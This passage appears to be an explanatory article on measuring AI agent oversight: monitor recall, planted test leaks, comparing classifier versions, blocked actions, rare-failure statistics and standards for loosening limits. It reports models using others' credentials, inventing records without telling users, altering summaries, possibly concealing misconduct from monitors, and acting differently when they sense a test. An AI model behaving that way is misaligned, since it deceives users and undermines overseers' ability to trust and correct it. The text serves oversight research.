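In the third row, true crossings rise by a fifth while detected crossings fall by a quarter:

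240 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 45

A manager who saw only the totals might congratulate the team and loosen the limit.

Dividing each count by the number of runs watched exposes this mistake. The monitor watched 80,000 runs in the first year and 50,000 in the second, so detected crossings rose from 7.5 to 9 per 10,000 watched runs. Because the counts are so small, the ratio of the second rate to the first has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.8. The company can't be sure that behaviour got worse, but it has no reason to think that behaviour improved. Counting runs by type of task would similarly reveal the case in the last row, where the agents do fewer risky runs but cross the limit just as often per risky run.

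The company needs planted test events to detect a fall in recall, because the denominator, the number of watched runs, stays the same when recall falls. If the company plants 200 realistic leaks each year and the monitor catches 150 in the first year and 112 in the second, recall has almost certainly fallen. With only 20 planted leaks a year, a drop from 15 caught to 11 could easily be chance.

If the company has changed the monitor, it can also run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, made a similar comparison for Anthropic. It wrote synthetic attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12%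 to 7%.

Comparing two versions case by case shows losses that don't appear in a single overall rate. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, and the new one catches six of those but misses two of the other 88. Total misses fall from 12 to eight, but the company should still look closely at the two new ones, since they may share a cause that it can fix.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of environments where its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not report a detection rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

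While these replays compare monitors, OpenAI compares models by having each one continue a fixed set of real conversations, with identifying details removed, from the same point. Each model then gets the same mix of tasks, which isn't the case in ordinary traffic. But if a newer model conceals more of its misconduct, the monitor may miss more of it, so people still need to read some of the unflagged conversations.

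### What a company can't learn from its own records

OpenAI acknowledges that blocking an action limits what it can learn about how a model would act without the block. If a filter stops an agent from uploading one customer file, nobody knows whether the agent would have stopped there or sent the whole folder. When Claude Code blocks an action, it sends the agent a message explaining why and asking it to find a safer way. The agent's next action is a response to that message, so the agent may look better behaved than it would have been without the message.

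To find out what an agent would have done if a blocked upload had gone through, engineers can copy the session into a closed environment and let a simulated upload succeed. Removing the real block to find out would be reckless. OpenAI does something similar when it compares models, using a separate language model to imitate real tools' replies. The simulation has to be convincing, because a capable agent may notice an inconsistent reply and behave as it would in a test.

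OpenAI also warns that rare failures may take a long time to observe. Suppose an agent causes a particular failure in one of every 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, a company needs 300,000 runs for a 95% chance that the failure occurs at least once. The company in the example watches 80,000 runs a year with 75% recall, which is equivalent to 60,000 fully observed runs:

300,000 ÷ 60,000 = 5 years

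By the time a rare failure appears in the records, the company will probably have replaced the model several times. OpenAI therefore uses auditor agents that look for rare failures by repeatedly changing a task and watching how the model reacts. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

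OpenAI described the six reports it published in September as individual instances that should not be "considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The 27 altered summaries, for instance, could be a large or tiny share of those the model wrote. The reports also leave out some known cases. If OpenAI published twice as many reports next year, its models might be behaving worse, or its staff might be flagging more.

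### Using records to loosen a limit

Records of needless blocks and routine approvals are evidence that a limit is too strict. Keeping such a limit can reduce safety. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands, so routine approvals are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Suppose a company requires approval for every invoice an agent sends, and staff approve all 2,000 in a year. The company should not drop the requirement on that basis, but it could have someone read 300 of the invoices, chosen at random. If none contains another customer's data, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all the invoices do. That might still mean 20 leaks a year, so the company could exempt only invoices whose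 customer number matches the recipient's, and have software check the match. It could then plant a few mismatched invoices to test the check.

There is good reason to worry that companies will use their records mainly to loosen limits. Needless blocks are easy to count because each one annoys somebody, but an AI system may overstep a limit without anyone noticing. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4%, or about 40 needless blocks per 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but had only 52 labelled examples of real oversteps for its test. Companies also profit from speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes, though those customers chose to adopt it, so the review may not explain the whole difference.

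Loosening a limit should therefore require the same standard of evidence as tightening one. A proposal to loosen a limit should estimate how many more crossings the change would allow and how much time it would save. Someone who doesn't benefit from the time saved should decide whether to approve it for a trial period, after which the old rule should return automatically unless the results support the change. The log should keep both versions of the rule, the evidence and the name of the person who approved the change.

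Stating in advance what would justify loosening a limit also helps. OpenAI plans to keep its ban on live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but it hasn't explained what those improvements would be. OpenAI could, for example, require a year without an undetected escape in continuous testing by attackers from outside the company. Without such a condition, outsiders will struggle to tell whether OpenAI lifted the ban because its safeguards improved or because the ban became inconvenient.
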